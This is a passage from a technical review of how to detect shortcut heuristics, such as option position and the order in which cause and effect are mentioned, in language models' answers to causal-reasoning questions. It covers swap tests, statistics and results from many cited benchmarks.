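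The noisy prefix lowered accuracy by an average of 16.1 points after training on written reasoning and 9.2 points after implicit training. Part of that difference may arise because implicit training begins by dropping feedback on the earliest words, where the irrelevant text is. Wang, Zhu and Li say the procedure may teach a model to ignore such prefixes.

The opposite structures may leave another shortcut. In the typing example, budget week is obviously unrelated to the other two events. A model could learn to check whether one event is unrelated to the others and combine this with the question form to answer both questions correctly, without knowing which event causes which.

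CausalFlip provides little evidence about position. Its answers are "yes" and "no", so there are no option slots to swap. Its templates mention the supposed cause before the supposed effect, so a model that follows order of mention gives the same answers as one that always says "yes", as in a plain reversed-direction pair. Because the other half of each pair is in the training data, the published scores are accuracies on individual questions. Studying order with these events would require adding passive wordings and asking both questions of a model that wasn't trained on either.

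### Keeping the evidence and changing what it is about

Kong and Li (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Target*, repeat the evidence word for word and change the causal question. Suppose a study compares schools that adopted a new program with schools that did not, and the two groups had similar trends in sixth-grade mathematics beforehand. The similar trends support the comparison if the question is about sixth-grade mathematics, but they do not address a question about ninth-grade mathematics.

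The model has four options: the evidence favors the condition in question, leaves it unresolved, challenges it, or concerns the wrong target. In all 49 pairs, the correct answer to one question is "wrong target" and the correct answer to the other is "favors" or "challenges". A model that reacts only to whether the evidence sounds good or bad gives the same answer twice and fails the pair. So does a model that always picks the option in the same position.

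Like Ding and Zhang, Kong and Li used a linear probe, which they trained on a separate set of 144 prompts to predict the right label from a model's activations at the end of the prompt. They did not have the models write answers. The probe got both labels right for 21 pairs with Qwen2.5-7B, 21 with Qwen3-8B and 18 with Llama-3.1-8B. With the evidence removed, the Qwen2.5 probe got no pairs right. The activations therefore contain some information about whether the evidence fits the question, but this does not show that the models would use it in an answer.

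Kong and Li also checked which of the four option letters Qwen2.5 rated most likely, which is closer to a real answer. The top-rated letter was right for both questions in only four "favors" pairs and in none of the 24 "challenges" pairs. When they trained a classifier on the four letter scores, which can correct for a constant preference between letters, it got both questions right in eight pairs, four of each kind. Some of the failures may therefore come from a bias against option C or against the verdict "challenges". Because "challenges" was always option C, telling these biases apart would require presenting the options in different orders.

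### Why exchanging the variables is not enough

A similar problem affects the direction questions that researchers commonly use in causal discovery. In *Sequential Causal Discovery with Noisy Language Model Priors*, option A makes the first-named variable the cause and option B the second. Vashishtha and colleagues use the same order in their general template, with "no causal relation" as option C. *IRIS* (2025) lists the same three answers as arrows without letters. An obvious check is to exchange the two variables and ask again:

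| Order of variables | Option A | Option B | Correct | Always A | First-named event is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hammer, toe | hammer caused toe | toe caused hammer | A | A | A |
| toe, hammer | toe caused hammer | hammer caused toe | B | A | A |

The exchange shows that something is wrong, because a model using either shortcut picks a different cause the second time. But it changes the option slot and the order of mention together, so both shortcuts lead to the same answers.

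The results in *Sequential Causal Discovery with Noisy Language Model Priors* seem to include an example of this. One of its test graphs, Asia, has eight variables, or 28 pairs, and eight true arrows. At the least random setting, GPT-3.5 Turbo found all eight, but only 24% of the arrows it drew were correct, so it must have drawn about 33. Each answer to this prompt gives at most one arrow, so at least five pairs must have received arrows in both directions. This happens when a model picks A in both orders or B in both orders. The results don't show whether the model was following the slot or the order of mention.

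If the tester asks about each pair only once, these contradictions disappear, but the model can still answer by position. Vashishtha and colleagues found that pairwise prompts often lead to cycles, in which X causes Y, Y causes Z and Z causes X. A model that always picks A never produces a cycle if the variables in every pair follow the order of one fixed list, because every arrow then runs from an earlier variable to a later one. If the order within each pair is random, the same model produces a cycle in one out of four sets of three variables. So a graph without cycles is not evidence that the model ignored position.

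A model that always picks A will find every true arrow if the list puts causes before effects. *Sequential Causal Discovery with Noisy Language Model Priors* describes its Earthquake graph in such an order: burglary, earthquake, alarm, and calls from John and from Mary. If the ten pairs followed that order, always picking A would find all four true arrows, and 40% of the model's arrows would be correct. GPT-4o also found all four, and 67% of its arrows were correct. The higher precision is evidence that GPT-4o rejected some false arrows, but finding all the true ones is not evidence that it knew their direction.

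Even when the answer key is balanced, the order of the options can follow the order in which the question names the variables. Vashishtha and colleagues include ten different worked examples in their prompt, and the correct answer is A in four, B in three and C in three. But in nine of the ten, option A makes the first-named variable the cause. In the exception, the question names heart disease before smoking, and option A makes smoking the cause.

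### Four prompts that separate slot from order of mention

Passive wording separates the two shortcuts because it puts the effect before the cause. The four prompts below combine both option orders with active and passive wording. Each begins with "Which statement is true?", which names neither event, so the first event the model reads is the one at the start of option A.

| Prompt | Option A | Option B |
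|---|---|---|
| 1. Active | The dropped hammer caused the broken toe. | The broken toe caused the dropped hammer. |
| 2. Active, options swapped | The broken toe caused the dropped hammer. | The dropped hammer caused the broken toe. |
| 3. Passive | The broken toe was caused by the dropped hammer. | The dropped hammer was caused by the broken toe. |
| 4. Passive, options swapped | The dropped hammer was caused by the broken toe. | The broken toe was caused by the dropped hammer. |

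Each way of answering now produces its own pattern:

| Prompt | Correct | Always A | Always B | First-named event is the cause | Second-named event is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | B | A | B |
| 2 | B | A | B | A | B |
| 3 | A | A | B | B | A |
| 4 | B | A | B | B | A |
| Number right | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In prompt 3, for example, the toe comes first, so a model that takes whatever comes first as the cause has to choose option B, which makes the toe the cause of the dropped hammer. A model using any one of the shortcuts gets two of the four prompts right, and each shortcut gives a different pair of right answers. A model that guesses at random gets all four right one time in 16.

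Answers to a single item can be hard to interpret. A model that answers A, B, A, A matches the correct pattern in three places, but it also matches "always A" in three places. Over many items, the accuracies on the four prompts give a clearer picture. If these are a₁ to a₄, then

effect of the slot = ½(a₁ + a₃ − a₂ − a₄)

effect of order of mention = ½(a₁ + a₄ − a₂ − a₃)

The slot effect is the average accuracy when the correct statement is option A minus the average when it is option B. The order-of-mention effect is the average accuracy when the true cause comes first minus the average when it comes second. If passive sentences are harder to understand, and equally so in both option orders, accuracy on prompts 3 and 4 falls by the same amount and neither effect changes.

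Suppose a model scores 95%, 65%, 75% and 85% on the four prompts. The slot effect is 10 points and the order-of-mention effect is 20. Exchanging the variables in an active prompt compares only prompts 1 and 2, whose scores differ by 30 points, the sum of the two effects. A model that scores 80%, 80%, 95% and 65% would pass this exchange test because its scores on prompts 1 and 2 are equal. But it has a slot effect of 15 points and an order-of-mention effect of −15, which means it tends to take the event mentioned second as the cause, and the two effects cancel out in the active prompts.

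Both options in a prompt should be in the same voice, active or passive. If the options are "The hammer caused the broken toe" and "The hammer was caused by the broken toe", the hammer comes first in both, but a model that merely tends to pick active sentences would give the same answers as one that takes the first event as the cause.

These four prompts do not detect every use of order. A model may judge each option separately by whether it presents its first event as the cause. Both options in an active prompt fit that rule and neither option in a passive prompt does, so the rule favors neither option. The four yes/no wordings of the hammer question test for this better because each contains only one statement.

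If a passage comes before the question, the tester also needs to vary the order in which the passage mentions the two events. If that order is fixed, a model that takes the first event in the passage as the cause gets all four prompts right or all four wrong. Using both orders makes eight prompts. The same applies to an opening sentence that names the two variables, and to the full list of variables that Vashishtha and colleagues place before each question.

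Adding "neither caused the other" as a third option allows tests of events that share only a common cause. If this option always comes last, a preference for the last slot can't be distinguished from a preference for "neither". Three options have six possible orders, so a complete design with both wordings takes 12 prompts per item. A smaller design rotates the options so that each appears once in every slot, which takes three orders and six prompts. It still separates the two preferences, but it tests only one order of the two causal statements for each position of "neither".

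## Swapping the answer options

The swap test is the simplest check for the option-position heuristic. The tester asks the same question again with the options in a different order and sees whether the model still chooses the same content. The test works on any multiple-choice question, including COPA items and the direction questions of causal discovery. If the options name both events, the tester also needs the passive wordings.

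### The procedure

1. Fix the wording. Only the option texts move. The instructions, the worked examples and the labels A, B and C stay where they are. An option such as "neither of the above" has to become "neither event caused the other", because it will not always come last.
2. Present every order. With three or more options, rotating them through the slots is a cheaper substitute.
3. Repeat each prompt several times without changing anything, to learn how often the model's answer varies anyway.
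4. Record both the content and the slot of every choice.
5. Count the items on which the content changed, and test whether these flips lean toward one slot.

In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues used similar measures for 15 models that grade other models' answers. They report repetition stability (agreement between identical runs), position consistency (agreement between the two orders) and preference fairness (whether a model favors one slot).

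A test that uses only some of the possible orders will miss some flips. Khan and L (2026), in *Maya a1*, measured this with Laya, a small model that scores each option instead of writing an answer. Among items on which Laya's choice changed somewhere in the full set of orders, two random orders revealed the change in 77% of those with three options, 56% of those with five and 48% of those with twelve. Four orders revealed it in 92% of the five-option items and 82% of the twelve-option items. A flip rate from two orders is therefore not comparable with one from the full set.

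### Separating order from ordinary variation

Most models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get different answers. Suppose a model picks the hammer in 90% of runs when the hammer is option A and in 60% when it is option B. Two runs in the first order disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1) and two runs in the second order disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), for an average of 33%. A run in the first order and a run in the second disagree 42% of the time (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6). A tester who ran each order once would report a flip rate of about 42% for items like this, but most of that disagreement would occur without any swap.

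The difference between 42% and 33% is 9 points, which is the square of the shift from 90% to 60%. This holds in general. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of choosing a given option in the two orders, then

disagreement between orders − average disagreement within orders = (p₁ − p₂)²

The right-hand side is zero only if the order makes no difference to that item. With more than two options, it becomes half the sum of the squared shifts for all the options.

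Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to 0 removes most of the ordinary variation in a model's answers. But the tester then sees only the model's top choice in each order, so a drop in an option's probability from 51% to 49% looks the same as a drop from 99% to 1%.

### Testing whether flips favor one slot

When there are two options, a flip means that the model picked the same slot both times. Suppose a tester runs 200 items once in each order:

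| Result | Items |
|---|---|
| Same content in both orders | 140 |
| First slot both times | 45 |
| Second slot both times | 15 |

The flip rate is 30%, and 75% of the flips follow the first slot. The sign test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the model had no slot preference, in which case each flip would be equally likely to go either way. This holds even if the model answers partly at random, because randomness is equally likely to add flips in either direction. If the model picks the hammer with probability p in either order, it picks the first slot twice with probability p(1 − p) and the second slot twice with probability (1 − p)p, which is the same.

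The probability of a split at least as uneven as 45 to 15, in either direction, is

p-value = 2 × [C(60,45) + C(60,46) + … + C(60,60)] / 2⁶⁰ ≈ 0.00013

where C(60,45) is the number of ways to choose 45 items out of 60. That is about one chance in 7,400, so the lean toward the first slot is very unlikely to be luck. The 140 stable items do not enter the calculation. With 60 flips, a split of 39 to 21 would still fall below the usual threshold of 0.05, with a p-value of 0.027, while 38 to 22 would just miss it at 0.052. With five flips or fewer, the test can't reach the threshold even if every flip goes the same way, because 2/2⁵ is 0.0625.

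Each item should count only once. A tester who runs each item ten times in each order can use the majority answer for each order, but should not count those runs as ten separate flips.

Counting how often the model picks each slot makes the preference look weaker, because each stable item adds one pick to each slot. In the example, which has 140 stable items, the model picks the first slot in 230 of its 400 answers, or 57.5%.

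Order can affect a model's answers even when they split evenly between the first and second positions. In *Fragile Preferences* (2025), models choosing between résumés or between colors favored the first option when all the options were good and later options when they were worse. In a test with equal numbers of both kinds of choice, these preferences could cancel out, leaving a high flip rate but no overall lean. The repeated runs would still reveal the effect, because answers would differ more between orders than within the same order.

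### Candidate confounders in the Coronary Drug Project

In *Do LLMs Act as Repositories of Causal Knowledge?*, Huntington-Klein and Murray (2024) applied a swap test to a real causal problem from the Coronary Drug Project. This trial ran from 1965 to 1985 and tested drugs in men who had already had a heart attack. In the placebo group, death rates differed by 13.1 percentage points between men who took their pills as assigned and men who did not. A placebo should have little effect on mortality, so most of this gap probably came from confounders, such as differences in health that affected both adherence and survival. Later researchers adjusted better for confounders and reduced the gap to 2.5 points.

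Huntington-Klein and Murray collected 172 variables from this trial and the later studies of it. Experts had considered most of them as possible confounders, and another 60, such as blood type, were very unlikely to be confounders. For each variable, the prompt described patients who had been told to take a medication, and the model had to classify the variable as (A) not a confounding variable, (B) a confounding variable, or (C) not sure. The prompt included three worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each answered every prompt ten times at a temperature of 0.7.

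The researchers then changed the order to (A) not sure, (B) not a confounding variable, (C) a confounding variable. For each order, they sorted the variables by whether the model called them confounders in none, some, or all of the ten runs.

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Same result in all ten runs of the original prompt | 65.1% | 63.4% |
| Category changed after reordering | 36.7% | 65.7% |
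| Changed from never to always, or the reverse | 4.6% | 16.3% |
| Cohen's kappa between the two orders | 0.41 | 0.13 |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Swapping the options gave kappas of 0.41 and 0.13. Huntington-Klein and Murray got the same two values when they compared the original prompt with one that had no worked examples and asked for an immediate answer, so swapping the options changed the results about as much as removing the reasoning did.

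The second row of the table includes random variation between runs as well as the effect of order. Even under the original prompt, Claude gave mixed results for about 35% of the variables and GPT-4o for about 37%. A model with a 95% chance of calling a variable a confounder, whatever the order, would do so in all ten runs in 60% of ten-run sets and give a mixed result in nearly all the others. Two such sets would put the variable in different categories 48% of the time, even though order has no effect.

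If a set of ten runs gives a mixed result with probability m, random variation alone would put two sets in different categories with a probability of about 2m(1 − m). For Claude, with 35% of variables mixed, this averages at most 45%, so random variation could in principle explain all of its 36.7%. The expression can never exceed 50%, so random variation can't explain all of GPT-4o's 65.7%.

The full swings from never to always are much clearer evidence. If order has no effect and the model calls a variable a confounder with probability p, the chance of ten out of ten in one order and none out of ten in the other is 2p¹⁰(1 − p)¹⁰. This is at most one in 524,288, when p is one half. Among 172 variables, random variation would almost never produce even one full swing, but Claude had 8 and GPT-4o had 28. These counts are a minimum, because they exclude variables that stayed in the mixed category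 despite large changes, such as from one run in ten to nine in ten.

The study used only two of the six possible orders, so it can't show what the models were responding to. "A confounding variable" moved from the second slot to the last while "not sure" moved from the last slot to the first, and "a confounding variable" never came first. A bias toward option B, a bias against the last slot, or more cautious answering when "not sure" came first could each have reduced the number of variables the models called confounders in the second order.

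### Option order in models from 2025 and 2026

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o are now old models. More recent measurements show that option order still changes answers, but those measurements come from non-causal tasks, and the size of the effect varies greatly.

The largest flip rates come from a test of literary judgment. Lech Mazur (@LechMazur, 2026) had models compare two lightly edited versions of the same story, then swapped their order. *Ingest*, a catalog entry for the benchmark's data, lists 193 story pairs and 10,422 answers, enough for 27 models to judge every pair in both orders. The median model flipped on 45% of the pairs for which it gave a definite preference, and GPT-5.4 flipped on 66%.

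A model that ignored order and chose at random would flip on at most half of the pairs, so random variation alone is a poor explanation for GPT-5.4's result. Random variation could explain a flip rate of 45%, but not the models' lean toward the first story, which they picked 63% of the time on average. Pairs with stable answers add equally to both positions, so the share of pairs on which a model picks the first story twice must exceed the share on which it picks the second story twice by about 26 points. For a model with a flip rate of 45%, those shares would be roughly 35% and 10%, a slightly stronger lean than in the 200-item example.

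Asking for ratings instead of a choice does not necessarily remove position bias. In *PERSO*, Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues (2026) had models judge which of two replies to a post on a Reddit debating forum had changed the poster's mind. To reduce position bias, they asked the models to rate each reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 4 and required the two ratings to differ. But one reply still comes before the other, and in the story benchmark the first version received ratings 0.26 points higher on average, on a seven-point scale.

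In *PERSO*, the successful reply comes first in 100 of the 200 cases, so a preference for one slot should not raise the average score. The best model, Qwen-3.5-397B, scored 76%. Because every flip contains one wrong answer, that score is consistent with any flip rate from 0% to 48%.

At the other extreme, Khan and L found almost no flips when they gave the open model gemma4-31b three sets of short classification questions and rotated the options through every slot. Its answer changed on one of 106 questions about sentiment (0.9%), two of 82 about hardware failures (2.4%) and none of 58 about support tickets. Three flips are too few to test whether the model favors a position. The questions were also easy by design. Another model wrote them, and Khan and L discarded any that that model later answered differently from its own intended answer. On the support tickets, gemma4-31b was right 96.6%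 of the time and never changed its answer, so it gave the same wrong answer to two questions in every order.

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* includes both a shuffled test and repeated runs, so the two can be compared. The shuffled test used 1,037 law school admission questions with five options each, in the original order and one other. The count includes only questions on which a model went from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so it omits switches between two wrong options. In a separate experiment, each model answered every question five times. If the five answers were not all the same, at least four of the ten pairs among them must differ, which gives a minimum for how often two runs under identical conditions give different answers.

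| Model | Changed between right and wrong after shuffling | Minimum disagreement between two identical runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.5% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.7% | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 3.1% | 2.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 6.2% | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 25.0% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 29.7% | 25.9% |

The columns measure slightly different things, and the two experiments may have used different settings, since GPT-5 scored 98.8% in one and 97.3% in the other. Still, shuffling the options does not seem to have changed many more answers than asking again would have.

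The paper concludes that the small models answered at random rather than by position, partly because about as many answers went from right to wrong as from wrong to right. That argument is weak because a model that always picked A would show the same symmetry if the correct answers were spread evenly over the positions in both versions. It is better evidence that the models chose each letter about equally often, which a model with a strong overall preference for one position would not do.

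### Reasoning before answering

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have found conflicting results on whether models depend less on the order of the options when they reason before answering. The kind of task seems to matter.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models (2026)* found that reasoning made position bias worse in choices between economic options. The estimated bias, where 0 means none and the sign gives the direction, changed as follows when the prompt asked the model to explain its reasoning first:

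| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.172 | 2.628 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.384 | 1.520 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.717 | 2.134 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.305 | −1.141 |

With written reasoning, the position bias grew in all four models and changed direction in one. The paper suggests that the reasoning may justify a choice the model already favored because of the option's position. But reasoning also generally made the choices less random. If the options' values also counted for more, a larger position term would not necessarily mean that position decided more choices.

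Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, found mostly the opposite on MMLU's four-option exam questions. They placed the correct answer in each slot in turn and subtracted each model's worst accuracy from its best. The flip rate must be at least as large as this gap, since accuracy can't differ by 8 points between two slots unless at least 8% of the answers change. The table shows the gaps in percentage points for four of their eight models, using prompts without worked examples.

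| Model | Direct answer | After "Let's think step by step" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

The gap shrank in six of the eight models. It stayed the same in GPT-5.2 and grew from 1.6 to 3.4 points in DeepSeek-V3.2. When the prompt included five worked examples, asking for reasoning raised GPT-5.2's gap from 2.2 to 8.1 points. Reasoning did not remove the effect in other languages either. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.2's gap on the Chinese questions was 20.8 points. Li and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V3.2 in its thinking mode, which writes a much longer chain of reasoning before answering. They found less position bias than in its standard mode and describe thinking models as nearly immune.

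The story benchmark does not fit that description, because GPT-5.4, the model with the highest flip rate, was running at its high reasoning setting. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) suggests why the results differ. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 tended to favor the last option when judging answers, but much less on factual questions than on questions of human preference. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, showed a similar tendency, so it may come from the DeepSeek models' training data and not from reasoning.

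Reasoning plausibly helps when a question has a correct answer, because the model then chooses by position less often. When two options are nearly equal, more reasoning may not produce a good reason to prefer either one. Some causal questions have a clear answer, such as whether a hammer broke a toe, but experts may disagree about others, such as whether a blood test result is a confounder. In Huntington-Klein and Murray's study, models reasoned step by step about questions of the second kind, and their answers still depended heavily on the order of the options.

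These comparisons mostly turn reasoning on or off, so they provide little evidence about the effect of its length. Comparing long and short answers within one test would not isolate that effect, because models tend to write more about harder questions and also flip more when they are unsure, so longer reasoning would coincide with more flips even if it did not cause them. A better test would give one model the same questions in both orders at several reasoning budgets, with repeated runs at each.

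### Why task difficulty makes the figures hard to compare

A model's flip rate depends on how often it guesses as well as on its slot preference, so the range of flip rates from zero to 66% does not mean that slot preferences vary as much. By the know-or-guess formula, a model that guesses on 60% of the questions and picks the first slot on 90% of those guesses flips on 49.2% of all questions. With the same preference but guesses on only 5% of the questions, it flips on 4.1%. The lean of the flips is the same in both cases, with nearly 99% following the first slot.

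On an easy test, there may be too few flips to measure the lean. A model with the same preference that knows 99% of the answers flips on 0.82% of the questions. A tester would need about 730 questions to expect six flips, the minimum for the sign test to reach the 0.05 threshold.

Tamba (2026) found this problem in *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, which tested GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 on questions from five MMLU subjects. Each question was asked with its answer options in every possible order, for a total of 24,000 calls. Position bias was statistically detectable only when a model's accuracy on a subject was between roughly 60% and 95%. Below that range, the difficulty of the questions obscured any bias, and above it the models made too few errors to reveal one. Tamba concludes that a lack of detectable bias in a frontier model on standard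 MMLU means "not measurable, not unbiased". The same caution applies to the law school test, on which five of the eight models scored above 97%.

The upper limit depends on the number of questions. If Tamba's questions all had four options, and so 24 possible orders, each model answered only 250 different questions. Li and colleagues used about 14,000 questions and could measure gaps of a few points in much stronger models.

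Hard questions, by contrast, raise the flip rate. Laya flipped on 89% of a small set of questions in Tamil and on none of the questions in Portuguese. Its accuracy was 36% in Tamil, with three options to choose from, and 82% in Portuguese. Over all 951 questions, it was right on 42% of those where it flipped and 79% of the others. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because an answer that changes can't be right in every order. But the contrast between languages shows how much a single model's flip rate depends on the questions.

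The studies also count flips differently. The story benchmark leaves out cases in which a model had no definite preference, Khan and L count any change across all rotations, and the law school test counts only changes between right and wrong answers. Two models' flip rates are therefore comparable only if they were measured on the same questions, with the same set of orders and the same counting method.

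None of these recent figures can replace a swap test on causal questions. Of the 2026 causal benchmarks, *CausalFlip* has no option slots to swap, and Kong and Li kept their four options in one order. Huntington-Klein and Murray intended their confounder test for reuse with later models. Running all 172 variables in all six orders, ten times each, would take 10,320 prompts per model. This would show whether a change in answers came from the position of "a confounding variable" or from listing "not sure" first.

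## Changing the order in which cause and effect are mentioned

A passage can mention the cause or the effect first without changing the causal story. "Because he dropped a hammer on his foot, he broke his toe" and "He broke his toe because he dropped a hammer on his foot" describe the same events and the same cause. If a model answers questions about the two versions differently, the order of mention is affecting its answers.

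| First event in the passage | Question | Correct | First event in the passage is the cause | First event in the question is the cause | Always "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | Did the hammer cause the broken toe? | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Hammer | Did the broken toe cause the hammer to drop? | no | no | yes | yes |
| Toe | Did the hammer cause the broken toe? | yes | no | yes | yes |
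| Toe | Did the broken toe cause the hammer to drop? | no | yes | yes | yes |

Only a model that follows the order in the passage changes its answers when the passage mentions the effect before the cause. Always answering "yes" or following the order in the question therefore can't explain a difference in accuracy between the two versions of the passage.

Difficulty can also explain a drop in accuracy when the effect comes first, because a model may lose track of the story and guess. Asking both questions about each story separates this explanation from reliance on passage order. Suppose accuracy falls from 100% to 70%. A model that follows passage order on 30% of the stories and reads the rest correctly would get both questions right for 70% of stories and both wrong for 30%. A model that guesses each answer separately on 60% of the stories and reads the rest correctly would get both right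 for 55%, both wrong for 15% and one right for 30%.

### Stories built from causal chains

Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, ran this test on three 2024 models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B. They built the narratives from invented chains of events and chains of real causal claims.

In the first experiment, a model invented unrelated events, Yamin and colleagues linked them into a chain, and the model wrote one sentence for each link. A forward telling starts with the first link and names each cause before its effect. A reverse telling starts with the last link and names each effect before its cause. For example, if an art exhibition leads to a wine tasting, which leads to a charity fundraiser, the reverse telling first explains that the fundraiser was made possible by the wine tasting, and then that the wine tasting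 resulted from the art exhibition. The researchers kept the stories simple so that the causes would be evident to a human, but they did not test this with readers.

The researchers then asked about ten pairs of events from each chain, counting indirect causes as causes. They compared five methods:

- a direct yes/no question about the narrative
- the same question with an instruction to reason step by step
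- the same question after three worked examples
- the narrative together with a causal graph that the model had extracted from it earlier
- the extracted graph alone, with the answers read directly off the graph and no further question to the model

With the first three methods, GPT-4o did very well on forward tellings and much worse on reverse ones. Accuracy on reverse tellings also tended to fall as the chains grew longer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did far better on forward tellings than on reverse ones.

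Step-by-step reasoning and worked examples made little difference to GPT-4o. The small effect of the worked examples is surprising, because one of them is an effect-first story with its correct answer. In that story, oxygen increased because plants grew, and the plants grew because of rain. The question is whether rain increased the oxygen. All three examples have the answer "yes", which may encourage "yes" answers, but it would do so for both tellings, so it can't explain the gap between them.

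### What the extracted graph shows

When answers came only from the extracted graphs, the accuracy gap between forward and reverse tellings disappeared for GPT-4o and nearly disappeared for Claude.

The reverse tellings are the informative half of this result, because a model that lists events in the order they appear would produce a perfect graph from a forward telling but get every pair wrong from a reverse one. GPT-4o must therefore have inferred the direction of most links from the wording, although its answers to direct questions about the same stories often contradicted its graph.

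Yamin and colleagues suggest, but say they have not proved, that building a graph makes the model consider the whole narrative, while a question about one pair lets it use the shortcut. Another possible explanation is the format of the task. In a later experiment, the graph prompt asks for a single chain containing all the events. Every pair then has exactly one direction, so the model can reverse a link but can't deny it, whereas a yes/no question allows both errors.

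Giving GPT-4o both the narrative and the graph removed the whole gain on narratives told in reverse order. The prompt listed the events in causal order and explained that each item causes every later item, so the model could have taken the answer from the list. Yamin and colleagues infer that it went back to the shortcut once the prompt included the narrative again.

That is plausible, but the graph-only and combined methods differ in two ways. Only in the combined method did the model have to answer a second question and see the narrative again. A sixth method, in which the model answers from the graph without the narrative, would show which difference mattered. If accuracy stayed high, the narrative would be the cause of the combined method's lower accuracy.

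### Chains from real causal claims

The second experiment used chains from CauseNet, a large collection of causal claims taken from Wikipedia and other web pages. GPT-4o wrote the sentences for one set of narratives. The other set used sentences from CauseNet's sources, and GPT-4o checked that neighbouring sentences followed logically.

Yamin and colleagues separated pairs that fit GPT-4o's general knowledge from the roughly 39% that conflict with it. In one conflicting pair, a chain leads from streambank erosion to higher prices, but GPT-4o did not identify erosion as a typical cause of higher prices. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy.

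| Method and telling | GPT-4o's sentences, no conflict | GPT-4o's sentences, conflict | Web sentences, no conflict | Web sentences, conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, forward | 97.9% | 65.5% | 95.5% | 48.0% |
| Direct, reverse | 95.9% | 45.6% | 92.4% | 27.4% |
| Step by step, forward | 97.9% | 80.5% | 96.1% | 59.6% |
| Step by step, reverse | 96.5% | 67.8% | 91.6% | 49.4% |
| Graph only, forward | 98.5% | 97.7% | 87.7% | 85.7% |
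| Graph only, reverse | 88.0% | 84.3% | 57.9% | 53.1% |

With direct questions, mentioning the effect before the cause roughly halves the odds of a correct answer (the number of right answers for each wrong one), whether or not the answer conflicts with the model's knowledge. For GPT-4o's own sentences, the odds fall from 46 to 23 without conflict and from 1.9 to 0.8 with it. For the web sentences, they fall from 21 to 12 and from 0.9 to 0.4. Accuracy falls by only 2 or 3 percentage points without conflict, compared with about 20 with it, because a model that is almost always right has few answers close enough to the borderline to change.

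Testers who use only familiar causal facts could easily miss the effect of mention order, because a model with a 2-point gap on those facts could have a 20-point gap on unfamiliar ones.

The table also shows that step-by-step reasoning helped on pairs in conflict, although Yamin and colleagues call it ineffective in their summary. It raised accuracy on reverse tellings of these pairs by 22 points in both sets and narrowed the gap between tellings to 13 and 10 points. When the model still failed, its written reasoning often used general knowledge to justify an answer that contradicted the story.

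The graph, by contrast, did not help with reverse tellings made of web sentences. If 39% of those pairs were in conflict, overall accuracy was about 67% for direct questions, 75% for step-by-step reasoning and 56% for the graph. Ordering the events at random would score 50%. For reverse tellings in GPT-4o's own sentences, the graph scored about 87%, barely above the 85% for step-by-step reasoning.

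Llama 3.1 8B also did worse on reverse tellings of the CauseNet chains. Its accuracy was 93.2% to 99.5% with graphs and 48.8% to 88.4% with direct questions, but these averages combine forward and reverse tellings. If they come mostly from forward tellings, listing the events in the order they are mentioned would be enough to produce the accuracy seen with graphs.

### How far the reverse stories were reversed

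The CauseNet tellings reverse the order of the links, but a sentence may still mention a cause before its effect. In one example, pollution causes climate change, which causes extreme weather, which causes natural disasters. GPT-4o's reverse telling begins with extreme weather leading to natural disasters, so those two events appear in causal order. Of the six possible pairs of events, the other five appear in the opposite order.

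When a story tells a causal chain in reverse but each sentence names its cause first, exactly one pair of events is first mentioned in causal order. That is one of three pairs in a chain of three events, one of six for four events and one of 36 for nine. A model that takes the event mentioned first as the cause would do worse on longer chains because a larger share of their pairs is reversed. The way the stories are built could therefore explain part of the decline in performance with chain length.

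The web version of the pollution story is even less reversed. Its first sentence says that climate change is increasing extreme weather events causing natural disasters, so three of the six pairs are in causal order. In another web story, about a chain from bankruptcy to anger, all six pairs are reversed. Stories labeled "reverse" therefore differ greatly in how much they are reversed, which probably makes the measured effect smaller than it would be if every story were completely reversed.

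GPT-4o's reverse stories are also repetitive. In its version of the bankruptcy chain, all three sentences end with nearly the same words about the sting of rejection. The forward and reverse stories therefore differ in style as well as order. Reordering the same sentences would avoid this, provided the result still made sense.

The CauseNet prompt asks whether "{cause}" has a causal effect on "{effect}", so the correct answer was apparently always "yes". If so, every error is a "no", and the scores can't distinguish reversing the link from denying any link. GPT-4o got 34.5% of the conflict pairs wrong in forward tellings of its own stories, even though the order of mention there favours "yes". Those errors look like denials based on general knowledge. Also asking whether "{effect}" has a causal effect on "{cause}" would show how many of the additional errors in reverse tellings were reversals.

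### Explicit and implicit causal wording

In *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) took texts from encyclopedias, news, and medical and scientific writing and rewrote each one in two versions, one mentioning the cause first and the other the effect first. They also added irrelevant details and intermediate events. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1, Gemini 1.5 and Falcon-40B, measuring recall (the share of true causal relations that a model found) and precision (the share of reported relations that were true).

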